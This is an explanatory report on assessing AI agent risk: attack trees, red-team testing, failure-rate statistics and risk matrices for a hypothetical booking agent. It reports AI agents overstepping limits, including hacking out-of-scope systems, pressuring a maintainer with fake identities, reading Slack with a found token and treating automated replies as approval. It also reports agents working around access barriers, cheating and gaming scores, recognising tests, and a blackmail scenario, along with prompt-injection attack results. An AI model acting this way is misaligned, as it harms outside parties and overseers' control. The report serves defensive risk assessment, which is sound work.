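Architectural controls have the same weakness, because the developer has to block every route from the agent to the harm, and the three scenarios show how easily one is left open. However, if the agent has a read-only database role, the database will refuse its writes whatever its instructions are, while an attacker can keep rewording an email until it gets past a filter. The read-only role also prevents mistaken updates, which a filter cannot do.

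A filter's main advantage is its breadth. When an attacker causes any of the nine scenarios, misdirecting the agent is one of the objectives, so a good filter makes all nine less likely. A read-only role protects only against changes to the database, and query limits only against overload. A developer with very little time might reasonably install a filter first, but shouldn't lower any score much because of it.

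The Cloud Security Alliance's assessment of OpenClaw starts from the code instead of the harm, applying MAESTRO layer by layer. It rates prompt injection through messaging channels as a critical threat, identifies the folder of code that receives the messages, and lists input sanitisation as the first mitigation. This is useful to OpenClaw's programmers, who can change that code for every user. The booking developer has more control over the database's permissions than over OpenClaw's code, and a tree that starts from the loss of bookings leads to those permissions more directly.

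### Several moderate routes

Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may underestimate the risk when several moderate routes interact. Suppose an attacker has three ways to get data out, each with a 30% chance of success, and the assessor rates each one Moderate. The rule then rates the objective Moderate too. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, which many assessors would call High.

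Taking the lowest value across objectives causes the opposite error, overstating the attacker's chance of success. If the attacker also has a 50% chance of misdirecting the agent, independent of the exits, the chance of achieving both objectives is 0.5 × 0.66, or about 33%. The rule gives 30%, the lower of 50% and 30%. The two errors almost cancel here, but with only one exit at 30%, the true figure would be 15%, half of what the rule gives.

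*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which is about attackers who use AI rather than attacks on agents, works with probabilities instead. It multiplies the probabilities when every step is necessary. For two independent alternatives, A and B, it uses P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B), so two routes at 30% give 51%. This avoids both errors but needs real probabilities, which an assessor who can only say "Moderate" doesn't have. The independence assumption is also doubtful for an agent. If the model recognises a hidden instruction as hostile, it will probably refuse to use any of the three exits, so the chance that at least one works could be much closer to 30% than to the 66% that independence would give.

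Like MATRA, *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), a healthcare case study, rates each risk by its single most plausible attack path. A practical compromise is to keep this rule for the score and record the number of open routes next to it. A scenario with one Moderate exit and another with five would then have the same score, but the developer could see which needs attention first.

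### A rival way to score the tree

Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, use the same highest-and-lowest rule but take the values at the bottom of the tree from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard way to rate software flaws. They study a hypothetical healthcare assistant that reads patients' records. For each attack step, they find a similar published flaw and reuse its exploitability score, which is calculated by multiplying values for four factors: how close the attacker must be, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs and whether a user has to do something.

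One of their trees has five ways for an attacker to gain control of what reaches the model.

| Way in | Exploitability | With one added control |
|---|---|---|
| Take over a user's computer | 3.89 | 2.22 (endpoint protection) |
| Steal a user's login | 2.84 | 1.23 (multi-factor authentication) |
| Be a malicious user | 2.84 | 1.23 (stricter user permissions) |
| Intercept a web session | 2.22 | |
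| Steal an API key | 2.07 | |

The highest value is 3.89. If the hospital adds only endpoint protection, which makes computers harder to take over, the highest value falls to 2.84 rather than 2.22, because an attacker can still steal a login or may already be a user. Multi-factor authentication then makes no difference until the hospital also deals with malicious users. As with the exits on the booking platform, the hospital gains little from any control until it has dealt with every easier route.

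The assessor has to decide which flaw resembles each step, so this method still depends on judgement, even though its published scores make it look more objective than MATRA. Where an attack on an LLM has no close match, Nagaraja and Bahsi choose a flaw by analogy. Their exploitability scores also leave out logging and alerts, which may limit the damage from an attack but don't make it harder to carry out.

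Their method does include the cost of controls, which MATRA's scores leave out. They give each control a cost level from 1 to 4, based on the engineering work, new infrastructure, upkeep and inconvenience to users. A list of permitted tool calls is typically at level 1 or 2, and multi-factor authentication is at level 3. The booking developer could use a similar scale to choose between a read-only role and approving every update. Approving every update may take little work to build, but it takes up time every day.

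### What a tree can miss

A tree contains only the attacks its author thought of. Schneier recommends asking someone else to add to it, and repeating this over several months if necessary. Van hamme and colleagues accept that their trees have this limit, but point out that the structure makes a gap easy to repair. If Telegram began to fetch ordinary links automatically, for example, the assessor would change one rating and see at once which scenarios it affected.

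Records of real attacks can also fill gaps in the tree. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, reports that MITRE's team mapped OpenClaw incidents to the ATLAS catalogue and looked for the techniques that attackers rely on. An assessor could check that each of these appears in the tree. *ThreatForest* generates a first draft of the tree from a system's source code. The code might not show that the developer left the container switched off, or that customers' addresses are on the allow-list, so someone who knows the deployment still has to correct the draft.

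Privacy can be at risk even when nobody attacks and the agent makes no mistake. The booking platform sends a customer's record to Anthropic whenever the agent looks it up. No tree in the case study would include this, because the system is meant to work this way. Van hamme and colleagues say that their assessment doesn't cover privacy-specific threats and that these need a separate method.

They have also demonstrated MATRA only on a single agent, and say that it may need extending for agents that pass messages to each other. *ATAG* (2025) is designed for that case. It uses attack graphs, in which routes can join and divide, and multiplies the scores along each path to find the riskiest. This takes account of every step, but a path of five steps, each with an 80% chance of success, scores only 33%. Splitting the same attack into more steps without raising the chance of each therefore makes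 it look safer.

Van hamme and colleagues published MATRA as a workshop paper in July 2026, and no one else seems to have applied it or published a reply yet. Their case study uses a hypothetical business, so it shows how the method works but not whether its scores predict real losses.

The scores rest on expert judgement, and the three-grade scales make them easy to give but coarse. In two of the three scenarios, changing one skill rating doubles the remaining risk from 3 to 6. Van hamme and colleagues argue that rating each vector separately at least lets someone else check the reasoning, and they suggest using results from attack tests and operating logs to improve the ratings. The booking developer could start with the Moderate rating for a wrong query, by giving the agent a few hundred update requests on a copy of the database and counting how many it gets wrong.

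## Testing an agent to estimate how likely failure is

An organisation could test the booking agent on a copy of the database and count its wrong queries, which would give a measured failure rate instead of a guessed likelihood. The same approach works for attacks, with a tester playing the attacker in what is known as red-teaming.

### Setting up the test

The scenarios should come from the threat model, so that each result applies to a particular branch of an attack tree. To test for the theft of customer data, the developer would write support emails with instructions hidden in attachments. To test for the mistaken update, they would write ordinary requests to cancel or move bookings, in the hurried style they use at work.

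The agent needs the same model, harness, instructions, tools and permissions in the test as it will have in use, because changing any of them could change the failure rate. It also needs the same limits on computing power and number of steps, because a test that stops the agent after ten steps will miss anything it would do at the fortieth. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that raising the cap on an agent's computing power changes its measured capability, though it did not study mistakes.

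Everything the agent can affect during a test has to be a copy. The database contains invented customers, outgoing email goes to a mailbox the developer controls, and the credentials open nothing outside the copy. The developer then counts failures from the database and the mailbox rather than from the agent's summary, which may leave out problems. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), two OpenAI models released in November 2026 fail to mention obstacles they met in reports on their work more often than GPT-6 Astra does.

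Testers need to count both how often an attack misdirects the agent and how often it gets data out, because these are separate objectives in the tree. Suppose the agent follows the hidden instruction in 12 of 200 runs, but the email allow-list and the other controls stop the data from leaving every time. The agent was misdirected in 6% of runs, so the platform's safety depends on those controls, which a count of stolen records alone would not show.

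Differences between the copy and the real system can also distort the result. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test in which two OpenAI models took over a simulated company network in every completed run. A configuration error had given the models a better starting position than AISI intended, and the network had no security team to respond to them. AISI disclosed both facts, but quoting the success rate without them would make a real network look easier to take over than the test showed.

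### From a failure rate to a likelihood

Suppose the developer gives the agent 300 differently worded update requests and it gets six wrong, a failure rate of 2%. With so few failures, the true rate could easily be higher or lower. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.9% to 4.3%, and intervals calculated this way contain the true rate about 95% of the time.

The next step is to work out what this rate means over a year. If each task fails with probability p, it succeeds with probability 1 − p. If the tasks are independent, all n of them succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one failure is:

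1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 50 update requests a year and a failure rate of 2%, the chance of at least one wrong query in a year is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The ends of the confidence interval for the failure rate give chances of 36% and 89%. The test therefore shows that a wrong query within the year is a realistic prospect, but it does not estimate the chance precisely.

Even a low failure rate makes at least one failure likely if an agent handles enough tasks. If the retailer's refund agent fails on one task in a thousand and handles 2,000 tasks, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%, and on average there would be two failures. A team told only that the agent is "99.9% reliable" would probably expect no failures.

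A test with no failures doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean runs would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 clean runs rule out rates above about 1% at 95% confidence, but not lower rates. Dividing three by the number of clean runs gives this upper limit approximately. At a rate of 1%, the refund agent would still make about 20 mistakes in 2,000 tasks.

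The chance of even one failure in those 2,000 tasks is below 5% only if the agent fails in fewer than about 0.0026% of tasks. To be confident of this from testing alone, the retailer would need roughly 117,000 runs without a failure. Showing that a failure is common takes far fewer runs than showing that it is rare. If a single failure would be unacceptable, the organisation should prevent it with a limit such as the read-only database role, and test that the limit works.

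AISI has released a tool, optstop, that helps assessors make good use of a fixed testing budget. It continues testing where the result is still uncertain and stops where the estimate is precise or stable enough.

### When failures are not independent

The formula can mislead if the runs have something in common, such as the same input. If the developer runs the same support email 300 times, the result shows how much the agent's response to that email varies by chance, but almost nothing about its response to other emails. An agent that always misunderstands the word "clear" might pass every run and then fail on the first real request to clear a Friday. Three hundred different requests are a better test, although repeating each one a few times helps to separate chance from a consistent error.

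Agents that share a model also tend to fail together. Suppose a company runs ten agents, each with a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one fails is about 9.6%, and it is almost impossible for all ten to fail at once. If they all receive the same inputs and fail on the same ones, there is a 1% chance that all ten fail, and otherwise none do. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but the company might cope easily with one failure at a time and be unable to cope with ten at once.

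Attackers cause the most serious problem because they learn from each attempt. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes GPT-Red, an OpenAI model trained to find prompt injections. It sends an attack and uses the response to improve the next one. Against GPT-5.1, it succeeded on 84% of scenarios it had not trained on, while human testers succeeded on a small share of the same set. Both attacked the same model, so the difference comes entirely from the attacker.

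OpenAI also used GPT-Red to attack an AI agent that runs a vending machine in its office. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals: it cut the price of one item to $0.50, listed an expensive new item at the same price, and cancelled another customer's order. An attacker could practise attacking the booking platform in the same way, because OpenClaw is open source and anyone can install a copy.

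Skilled people can also adapt their attacks. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that a team from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent and at first thought they were useless to an attacker. The team then combined them with a prompt injection, and the combined attack worked about half the time. If the testers had stopped a few days earlier, they might have recorded a success rate of zero. An assessor should therefore record how long the testers spent and whether they could adapt their attacks.

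### Measured success rates for prompt injection

Published success rates for prompt injection are hard to compare unless they come with the number of attempts and the defences in place. Gray Swan, a start-up that tests AI models, tried 1,810 selected attacks on agents that wrote code, used tools or operated a computer. OpenAI reports that, with safeguards on, at least one attack succeeded within 15 attempts in an average of 8.5% of scenarios for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, its earlier model.

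Gray Swan also publishes its own comparison of models from different companies. Its figures, which UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* relays from a TechCrunch article, are newer and cover a much wider range. Across 15 different attacks, the probability of a successful injection was 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Models with openly available weights, such as Nemotron, generally did worse than closed ones. Gray Swan says it funds these public assessments itself and controls the conclusions, though it has developed safety tests with Nvidia.

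| Test | Model attacked | Attempts | Defences | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's selected attacks | GPT-6 Astra | Up to 15 | Safeguards on | 8.5% |
| Gray Swan's selected attacks | GPT-5.6 Sol | Up to 15 | Not specified | 27.0% |
| Gray Swan's public comparison | Gemini 4 Argon | 15 different attacks | Not specified | 2.3% |
| Gray Swan's public comparison | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 15 different attacks | Not specified | 94.3% |
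| OpenAI's internal test, indirect injection | GPT-6 Astra | Average per attempt | Not specified | 0.21% |

The 0.21% in the last row is not directly comparable with the 8.5% in the first, because it counts single attempts and comes from different attacks. OpenAI also trains its models against GPT-Red and uses GPT-Red's attacks in this test, so Astra may be better prepared for those attacks than for someone else's.

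An assessor also cannot confidently convert between a success rate per attempt and one over several attempts. If all of Gray Swan's scenarios were equally hard and the attempts independent, 8.5% within 15 attempts would mean about 0.6% per attempt. But if the attack always worked in a few scenarios and never in the rest, the rate per attempt would also be 8.5%. The booking developer needs to know which of these is closer to the truth, because any customer could exploit a scenario where the attack always works on the first try.

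Gray Swan's selected attacks were also fixed in advance, so someone who adapted an attack to Astra might succeed more than 8.5% of the time. Even if 8.5% were exactly right for one determined customer, there would be about a 59% chance that at least one of ten such customers, acting independently, got through. These rates are useful for choosing a model, but they are too high to justify removing the limits on what the agent can do.

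### Mistakes and overreach in ordinary work

OpenAI has also measured failures without an attacker. In one test, agents used email, sales software and other office applications for tasks designed to cause mistakes, with ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar files. With a policy on when to ask for confirmation, GPT-6 Astra caused a harmful outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak, in 3.0% of cases, compared with 3.4% without the policy. The rates for GPT-5.6 Sol were 8.0% with the policy and 18.8% without it, so the policy helped Sol, the older model, much more.

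In another test, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks its employees had given to agents and had Astra continue each from a point in the original conversation. A monitoring model flagged 34 of the results (0.063%) as behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. In one case, Astra was investigating duplicate notifications when it found a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission.

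The rate in the difficult office tasks was nearly fifty times that in ordinary coding work. The two tests count different kinds of harm, so the comparison is rough, but the choice of scenarios has a large effect. An assessor should use a typical mix of tasks to estimate how many failures to expect in a year, and hard cases to find out what goes wrong when conditions are bad. If a company's own agent failed seriously in 0.063% of tasks, it would still have about a 71% chance of at least one such failure in 2,000 tasks.

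One OpenAI test is directly relevant to the booking platform's read-only role. It presented agents with a barrier, such as an access error, and counted how often they looked for a way round it. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol did this in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI ran the test without its system-level safeguards. Still, the result is a good reason to move the old credentials out of the agent's reach before relying on the role.

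A model that does well on one kind of failure may do badly on another. UA.News reports that in Gray Swan's comparison, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a 62.8% rate of exploiting gaps in the scoring instead of completing its task, compared with 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's Gemini 4 models had the lowest prompt injection rates. Both rates matter to the retailer because its refund agent reads text from strangers and could also game a satisfaction target.

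### Two results from the UK AI Security Institute

AISI published two striking failure rates in 2026, both from tests run under unusual conditions. In July, it gave agents hacking challenges inside a simulated network, with access to the open internet so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, says that agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent created fake identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

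Ten in 122 is about 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4.5% to 14% if the runs were independent, but they weren't, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. The rate also varied so much between the seven models that 8% doesn't describe any of them. AISI's counts imply that nine of the ten runs were among the 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5, a rate of 21%. The tenth was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol, a rate of 3%, and the other five models had none in a combined 44 runs.

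AISI had turned off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters against misuse, to measure the models' full abilities. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the permitted scope. OpenAI says the prompt named several systems as out of scope but did not explain how agents were allowed to use the internet. AISI found that these errors do not fully explain the behaviour, since some agents acted this way even when they had the instructions they needed.

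AISI then built a simulation based on such incidents and used it to test GPT-6 Astra before its release. The agent faced a difficult hacking task after earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other models simulated everything outside the agent, so it could not reach any real system. The cyber classifiers were also off in this test. Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

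OpenAI gives a lower figure for Astra in AISI's evaluation, 12% (60 of 499 runs), perhaps because it covers a different set of runs. The instructions in those runs left it unclear whether internet access was allowed. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra broke the rule in only 2 of 500 runs.

OpenAI's own test of similar behaviour ranked the same two models in the opposite order. The test gave them extremely hard hacking problems and included a tempting target outside the permitted scope. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol attacked the target in 55.4% of cases and Astra never did. OpenAI says it did not train Astra specifically for this test, but it does penalise cheating in training. Astra may have learned to leave a test's infrastructure alone without learning the same restraint towards other people's software. Because the rankings conflict, an organisation can't rely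 on one published test to determine which model is less likely to exceed its authority.

None of these percentages applies to the booking platform, because its agent has no instructions to break into anything and uses a commercial model with the usual safeguards. The effect of clear instructions probably does apply, so the developer should state what the agent may use the internet for. But clear instructions are not enough. The Decoder reports that five models cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs in other AISI tests, even though each task had clear rules.

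Astra often asked for permission before attacking, received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval. A developer at an ordinary business could face the same problem if an out-of-office message answers the agent's request. Before relying on human approval, the developer should test what the agent does when it gets no answer, an automatic answer or an ambiguous one.

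### When a model recognises a test

A model may behave differently if it notices that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, looked for signs of this awareness in GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning. OpenAI reports that, at the highest reasoning setting, Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 50.6% of samples. Because of this and the short time it had for testing, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

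GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being tested than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The blogger thezvi concludes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that future versions will always know they are being tested unless OpenAI changes course. Two versions are too few to establish that trend, but an assessor who reuses last year's tests should expect them to become less informative.

An agent's awareness that it is being tested can make the measured failure rate too low or too high. In Anthropic's blackmail scenario, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed less often when it wrote that it was being tested. In AISI's simulation, Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation and sometimes spotted real inaccuracies. If it attacked only because it had correctly concluded that nobody could be hurt, the 29.2% rate overstates the danger. An assessor therefore can't correct for awareness simply by adding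 a safety margin to the measured rate.

More realistic tests are harder for a model to recognise. OpenAI replayed its employees' coding tasks and had a judge model guess which of two records was the original. The judge chose the replay 42.6% of the time, and 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart. Astra still showed signs of test awareness in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 0.76% in the original records. When OpenAI removed the cases with such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This supports the finding that Astra did better, although a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

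The booking developer could replay old support emails with the customers' names changed, which would look more natural than messages from "Test User 1". Small clues may still reveal to the agent that it is being tested. In April 2026 AISI ran OpenClaw, the agent on the booking platform, in an isolated environment and tried to hide from it where it was running. The agent worked out the organisation's name and inferred the identity of a human operator.

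Some failures appear only in real use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic saw the model's most concerning behaviour only during later, monitored use inside the company. It argues for releasing agents in stages, with continuous monitoring and repeated authorisation. The developer could start with a few customers, approve every action and keep counting failures as it did in the test.

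### When the test itself does harm

An agent being tested can cause real damage if its actions reach outside the test environment. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed a break-in by autonomous agents. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI later confirmed the agents came from one of its internal cyber security evaluations. Hugging Face was a third party and had no part in deciding whether the test was safe.

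Anthropic found four incidents of its own, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cyber security evaluations. The same partner had built all four evaluations. Anthropic says Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, when it was actually connected. The models also ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic includes in its released products. Anthropic then ran a wider search, in which Claude reviewed 9.2 million records, and found no other cases as severe.

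AISI's July test belongs with these cases, although AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, so they did not escape from anything. Willison wrote that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies". On the day AISI disclosed the incident, OpenAI said that Irregular, another of its testing partners, had found one more case, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

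These evaluations involved hacking tasks and reduced safeguards, so they were more dangerous than a trial of a booking assistant. But a small business can make the same mistake of assuming that a test is harmless. If the developer copies the production database and leaves the customers' real addresses in it, a failed test could send 29,400 false cancellation notices.

AISI's security monitoring detected unusual traffic, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI has since decided to require a specific justification for internet access in a test, and it is adding monitoring that can block actions during a test. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* reports that OpenAI resumed training its most powerful models in October with stronger protection and no internet connection.

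Cutting off the internet makes a test safer but less realistic, and an agent may detect that many of its tools don't work. The booking developer can largely avoid this trade-off by supplying stand-ins: a few saved web pages, a mail server that accepts messages without delivering them, and a database of plausible invented customers. Before the first run, the developer should check by hand that an email from the copy goes nowhere and that its credentials fail on the production system. Someone should also watch the early runs and be able to stop them.

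## Building a risk matrix and knowing its errors

Tests help the booking developer estimate how often the agent fails, but a decision about the agent also depends on how much harm each failure does. A risk matrix combines the two in a grid, with likelihood along one side, impact along the other, and a rating such as Low or High in each cell. MATRA's table of scores from 1 to 9 is a small example. Organisations use matrices to sort a long risk register into risks that need work now and risks that can wait.

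### Defining impact and likelihood

People disagree about what "moderate" means, so each level needs a definition. *IT risk management*, a guide for businesses in Northern Ireland, defines impact by lost working time. A loss of up to half an hour is low, a complete shutdown for at least three days is medium, and an irrevocable loss is high. These levels are easy to apply, but an outage of one day fits none of them.

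The booking developer could use the scale below. Its first four rows would suit any system, and the last three cover harms that matter more when an agent acts by itself.

| | Minor | Significant | Major | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Under £1,000 | £1,000 to £5,000 | £5,000 to £25,000 | Over £25,000 |
| Customers affected | Under 20 | 20 to 100 | 100 to 500 | Over 500 |
| Legal duty | None | Keep a record | Notify a regulator | Notify a regulator and the people affected |
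| Time to recover | Under an hour | Under a day | Under a week | A week or more |
| Reversibility | One command undoes it | A backup restores everything | Some of it is permanent | Most of it is permanent |
| Spread before anyone can stop it | A few records | One business's data | The whole platform | Other companies' systems |
| Harm to outsiders | None | Nuisance | Lost money or data | Lasting harm or a break-in |

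An agent can delete a table as quickly as it can email 29,400 customers, but the developer can undo only the deletion. The row on spread includes speed because a single command can do all its damage before anyone notices, as happened at PocketOS. The last row covers harm to outsiders, as in the Medicare portal case.

Each risk takes the level of its highest row. *What's right with risk matrices?* (Talbot, 2017) gives similar advice and adds that the assessor should rate the worst credible outcome rather than the worst imaginable one. The scale also contains value judgements. For example, it gives a duty to notify a regulator the same severity as a loss of £5,000. Anyone who disagrees should change the table before scoring starts.

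Likelihood needs a stated period, because a failure that is unlikely this week may be almost certain within ten years. The UK's National Risk Register uses percentage bands. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) lists them as under 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and over 25%. Percentages work for a disaster that is unlikely to happen twice in the period, but an agent can make the same mistake every day. The top band would not distinguish a daily mistake from one expected every three years, so the developer should count events per year.

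| Likelihood | Minor | Significant | Major | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very frequent: over 5 times a year | Moderate | High | High | High |
| Frequent: 1 to 5 times a year | Moderate | Moderate | High | High |
| Occasional: once every 1 to 5 years | Low | Moderate | Moderate | High |
| Rare: less than once in 5 years | Low | Low | Moderate | Moderate |

The boundaries for cost and frequency rise fivefold from one band to the next. A loss of £1,000 to £5,000 that happens one to five times a year averages between £1,000 and £25,000 a year. A loss of £5,000 to £25,000 that happens once every one to five years averages the same, so both cells have the same rating.

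Like other risk criteria, the cell ratings should stay fixed once scoring begins. ProtectUK, a British counter-terrorism advice service, provides ready-made scales and acceptance criteria with its four-by-four matrix, which leaves users less room to adjust them later. An organisation's response to a High rating depends on its risk appetite.

Readers can easily misunderstand bands that grow this quickly. Sutherland and colleagues tested different matrix designs on 2,699 people in two online experiments about hypothetical flood risks. A matrix was not always clearer than a short text. Participants understood a matrix better when its labels grew as fast as the bands (1, 5, 25, 125, 625) than when they ran from 1 to 5. The participants read finished matrices, so the result is more useful for presenting risks to managers than for scoring the risks.

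### Scoring a risk and recording the evidence

"Database error" is too vague to score. Talbot recommends that each entry state the consequence, the asset, the source and the event. The developer might write that the agent (source) leaves a condition out of a database update (event) and cancels paid bookings (asset), which the developer must restore or refund (consequence).

The likelihood and the impact also have to describe the same event. With 50 update requests a year and a failure rate of 2%, the agent makes about one wrong update a year. The worst possible wrong update, the mass cancellation, has a Severe impact, but rating it as an annual event would exaggerate the risk because most wrong updates would do much less harm. Talbot solves a similar problem for a slippery kitchen floor by listing a minor injury, a major injury and a death as separate risks. Suppose the developer divides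 the wrong updates the same way.

| Bookings cancelled | Share of errors | Times a year | Cost each time | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few | 80% | 0.8 | £200 | Low |
| One business's whole calendar | 18% | 0.18 | £3,000 | Low |
| Thousands | 2% | 0.02 | £60,000 | Moderate |

The developer should write down where each number came from. The total of one error a year comes from 300 test runs, and the confidence interval for the failure rate corresponds to a range of 0.45 to 2.15 errors a year. The shares and costs are guesses. At 2.15 errors a year, the first two risks would both move up to Moderate, so a reviewer can see that a longer test might change those ratings.

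### Cox's critique

In the best-known critique of these grids, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argues that they distinguish too few risks, put some in the wrong order and depend on ambiguous inputs. A three-by-three grid with equal bands, in which likelihood and impact both run from 0 to 1, shows the first two problems.

| Likelihood | Impact 0–0.33 | Impact 0.33–0.66 | Impact 0.66–1 |
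|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66–1 | Low | Moderate | High |
| 0.33–0.66 | Low | Moderate | Moderate |
| 0–0.33 | Low | Low | Low |

A risk with a likelihood of 0.32 and an impact of 0.65 has an average loss of 0.21, the product of the two, and the grid rates it Low. A risk with a likelihood and an impact of 0.34 has an average loss of only 0.12, but the grid rates it Moderate. An organisation that followed the ratings would deal with the smaller risk first.

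Choosing different ratings would not solve this. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that Cox set three modest requirements. Every High risk must be larger than every Low one, a small change must not turn Low directly into High, and equal risks should get equal ratings as far as possible at the High and Low extremes. On a three-by-three grid with three ratings, only the ratings shown above meet all three requirements. Errors remain because points with the same product lie on a curve but cells have straight edges, so every curve passes through cells that also contain larger and smaller risks.

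In the example, the likelier risk is the less harmful one. If every pair in a register were like this, the grid would get every pair wrong, while a coin toss would get half of them right. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" for risks whose frequency and severity are negatively correlated. Agents' risks often follow this pattern, since an agent may make small mistakes every week and a disastrous one very rarely.

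Cox also found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of risks, for example fewer than 10%. If risks are spread evenly over the three-by-three grid, the share is 12%, because only a Low risk and a High risk are certain to be in the right order. Another 43% of pairs have the same rating, so the grid cannot rank them.

Equal bands also put nearly every serious risk in the bottom row, where even a 30% chance of the worst possible loss rates Low. The developer's fivefold bands avoid this and limit some of the errors. When only cost is counted, every High risk on that matrix has a larger average yearly loss than every Low one. However, two risks in the same cell can still differ by a factor of 25, and the cells at the edges have no upper limit.

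Those open-ended cells matter for an agent that does the same thing many times. If the retailer's refund agent overpays by £2 on 50 refunds a day, the retailer loses £36,500 a year, but the risk rates Moderate because each mistake is Minor. One loss of £6,000 a year rates High. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats an example from Cox and colleagues in which a US military standard produces the same error. A fuel leak of one ounce five times an hour loses 52.5 pounds a week but rates lower than a weekly spill of 10 pounds. The retailer can avoid the error by entering a year's overpayments as one loss.

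Cox argues that a risk matrix's inputs are ambiguous because nobody can objectively assign one severity category to an event whose outcome is uncertain. Two assessors may give opposite ratings to the same wrong update because one imagines three cancelled bookings and the other thousands. Splitting the risk by size reduces disagreement about impact, but the assessors then have to agree on how common each size is.

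### The case for keeping the matrix

Talbot accepts all of Cox's points but denies that they make matrices useless. He regards a matrix as a way to structure a discussion and pick out the risks that need attention, and says that choosing controls is the risk manager's job. He thinks it hardly matters whether a risk ranks third or fourth in the top ten. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* similarly argues that a matrix brings the main risks to senior managers without swamping them with information about minor ones.

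This is a good defence of a matrix that reliably separates the extremes, but it is weaker for the risks in between. An organisation that ignores everything rated Low would ignore the larger of the two risks in the three-by-three example. Talbot helped to build software for making matrices, so he isn't a neutral judge. But his kitchen example supports his point about controls. The risk from a leaking pipe is low, but the organisation should still call a plumber because the repair is cheap. The same reasoning applies to moving the production credentials out of the booking agent's reach.

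There is little evidence on whether matrices improve decisions. Cox noted in 2008 that hardly any research had rigorously tested this. Sutherland and colleagues tested whether people understood a matrix, but did not test whether organisations that used one suffered fewer losses.

### Estimating losses as distributions

Krisper would replace matrices with estimates of real quantities. In information security, the best-known way to do this is Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), in which risk depends on how often losses occur and how large they are. The assessor gives each of these as a range or a probability distribution rather than one number. A computer then simulates thousands of years. For each year, it draws a number of losses and a size for each loss, then adds up the sizes.

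If wrong updates occur independently at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−λ). In the developer's figures, λ is 1 for all wrong updates, 0.2 for those that cost £3,000 or more, and 0.02 for those that cost £60,000.

| Loss in one year | Chance |
|---|---|
| Any loss | 63% |
| £3,000 or more | 18% |
| £60,000 or more | 2% |

Plotted on a graph, these figures form a loss exceedance curve, which shows the chance of losing more than any given amount. The average loss is £160 + £540 + £1,200, or £1,900 a year, although in about two years out of three the developer would lose £200 or nothing. The mass cancellations account for £1,200 of that average, so a database limit that blocked them would save about £1,200 a year. The developer can compare that saving with the cost of setting up the limit, which it couldn't do if it knew only that the risk had fallen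 from Moderate to Low.

The weakness of this method is that the result depends mostly on rare, expensive events, and data about them are scarce. The developer guessed that 2% of errors would be mass cancellations. The test produced only six errors, and even if none of them was a mass cancellation, the true share could be as high as 39% at 95% confidence. At that share, mass cancellations would cost an average of £23,400 a year instead of £1,200. The Moderate rating in the matrix depends on the same guess, but less visibly.

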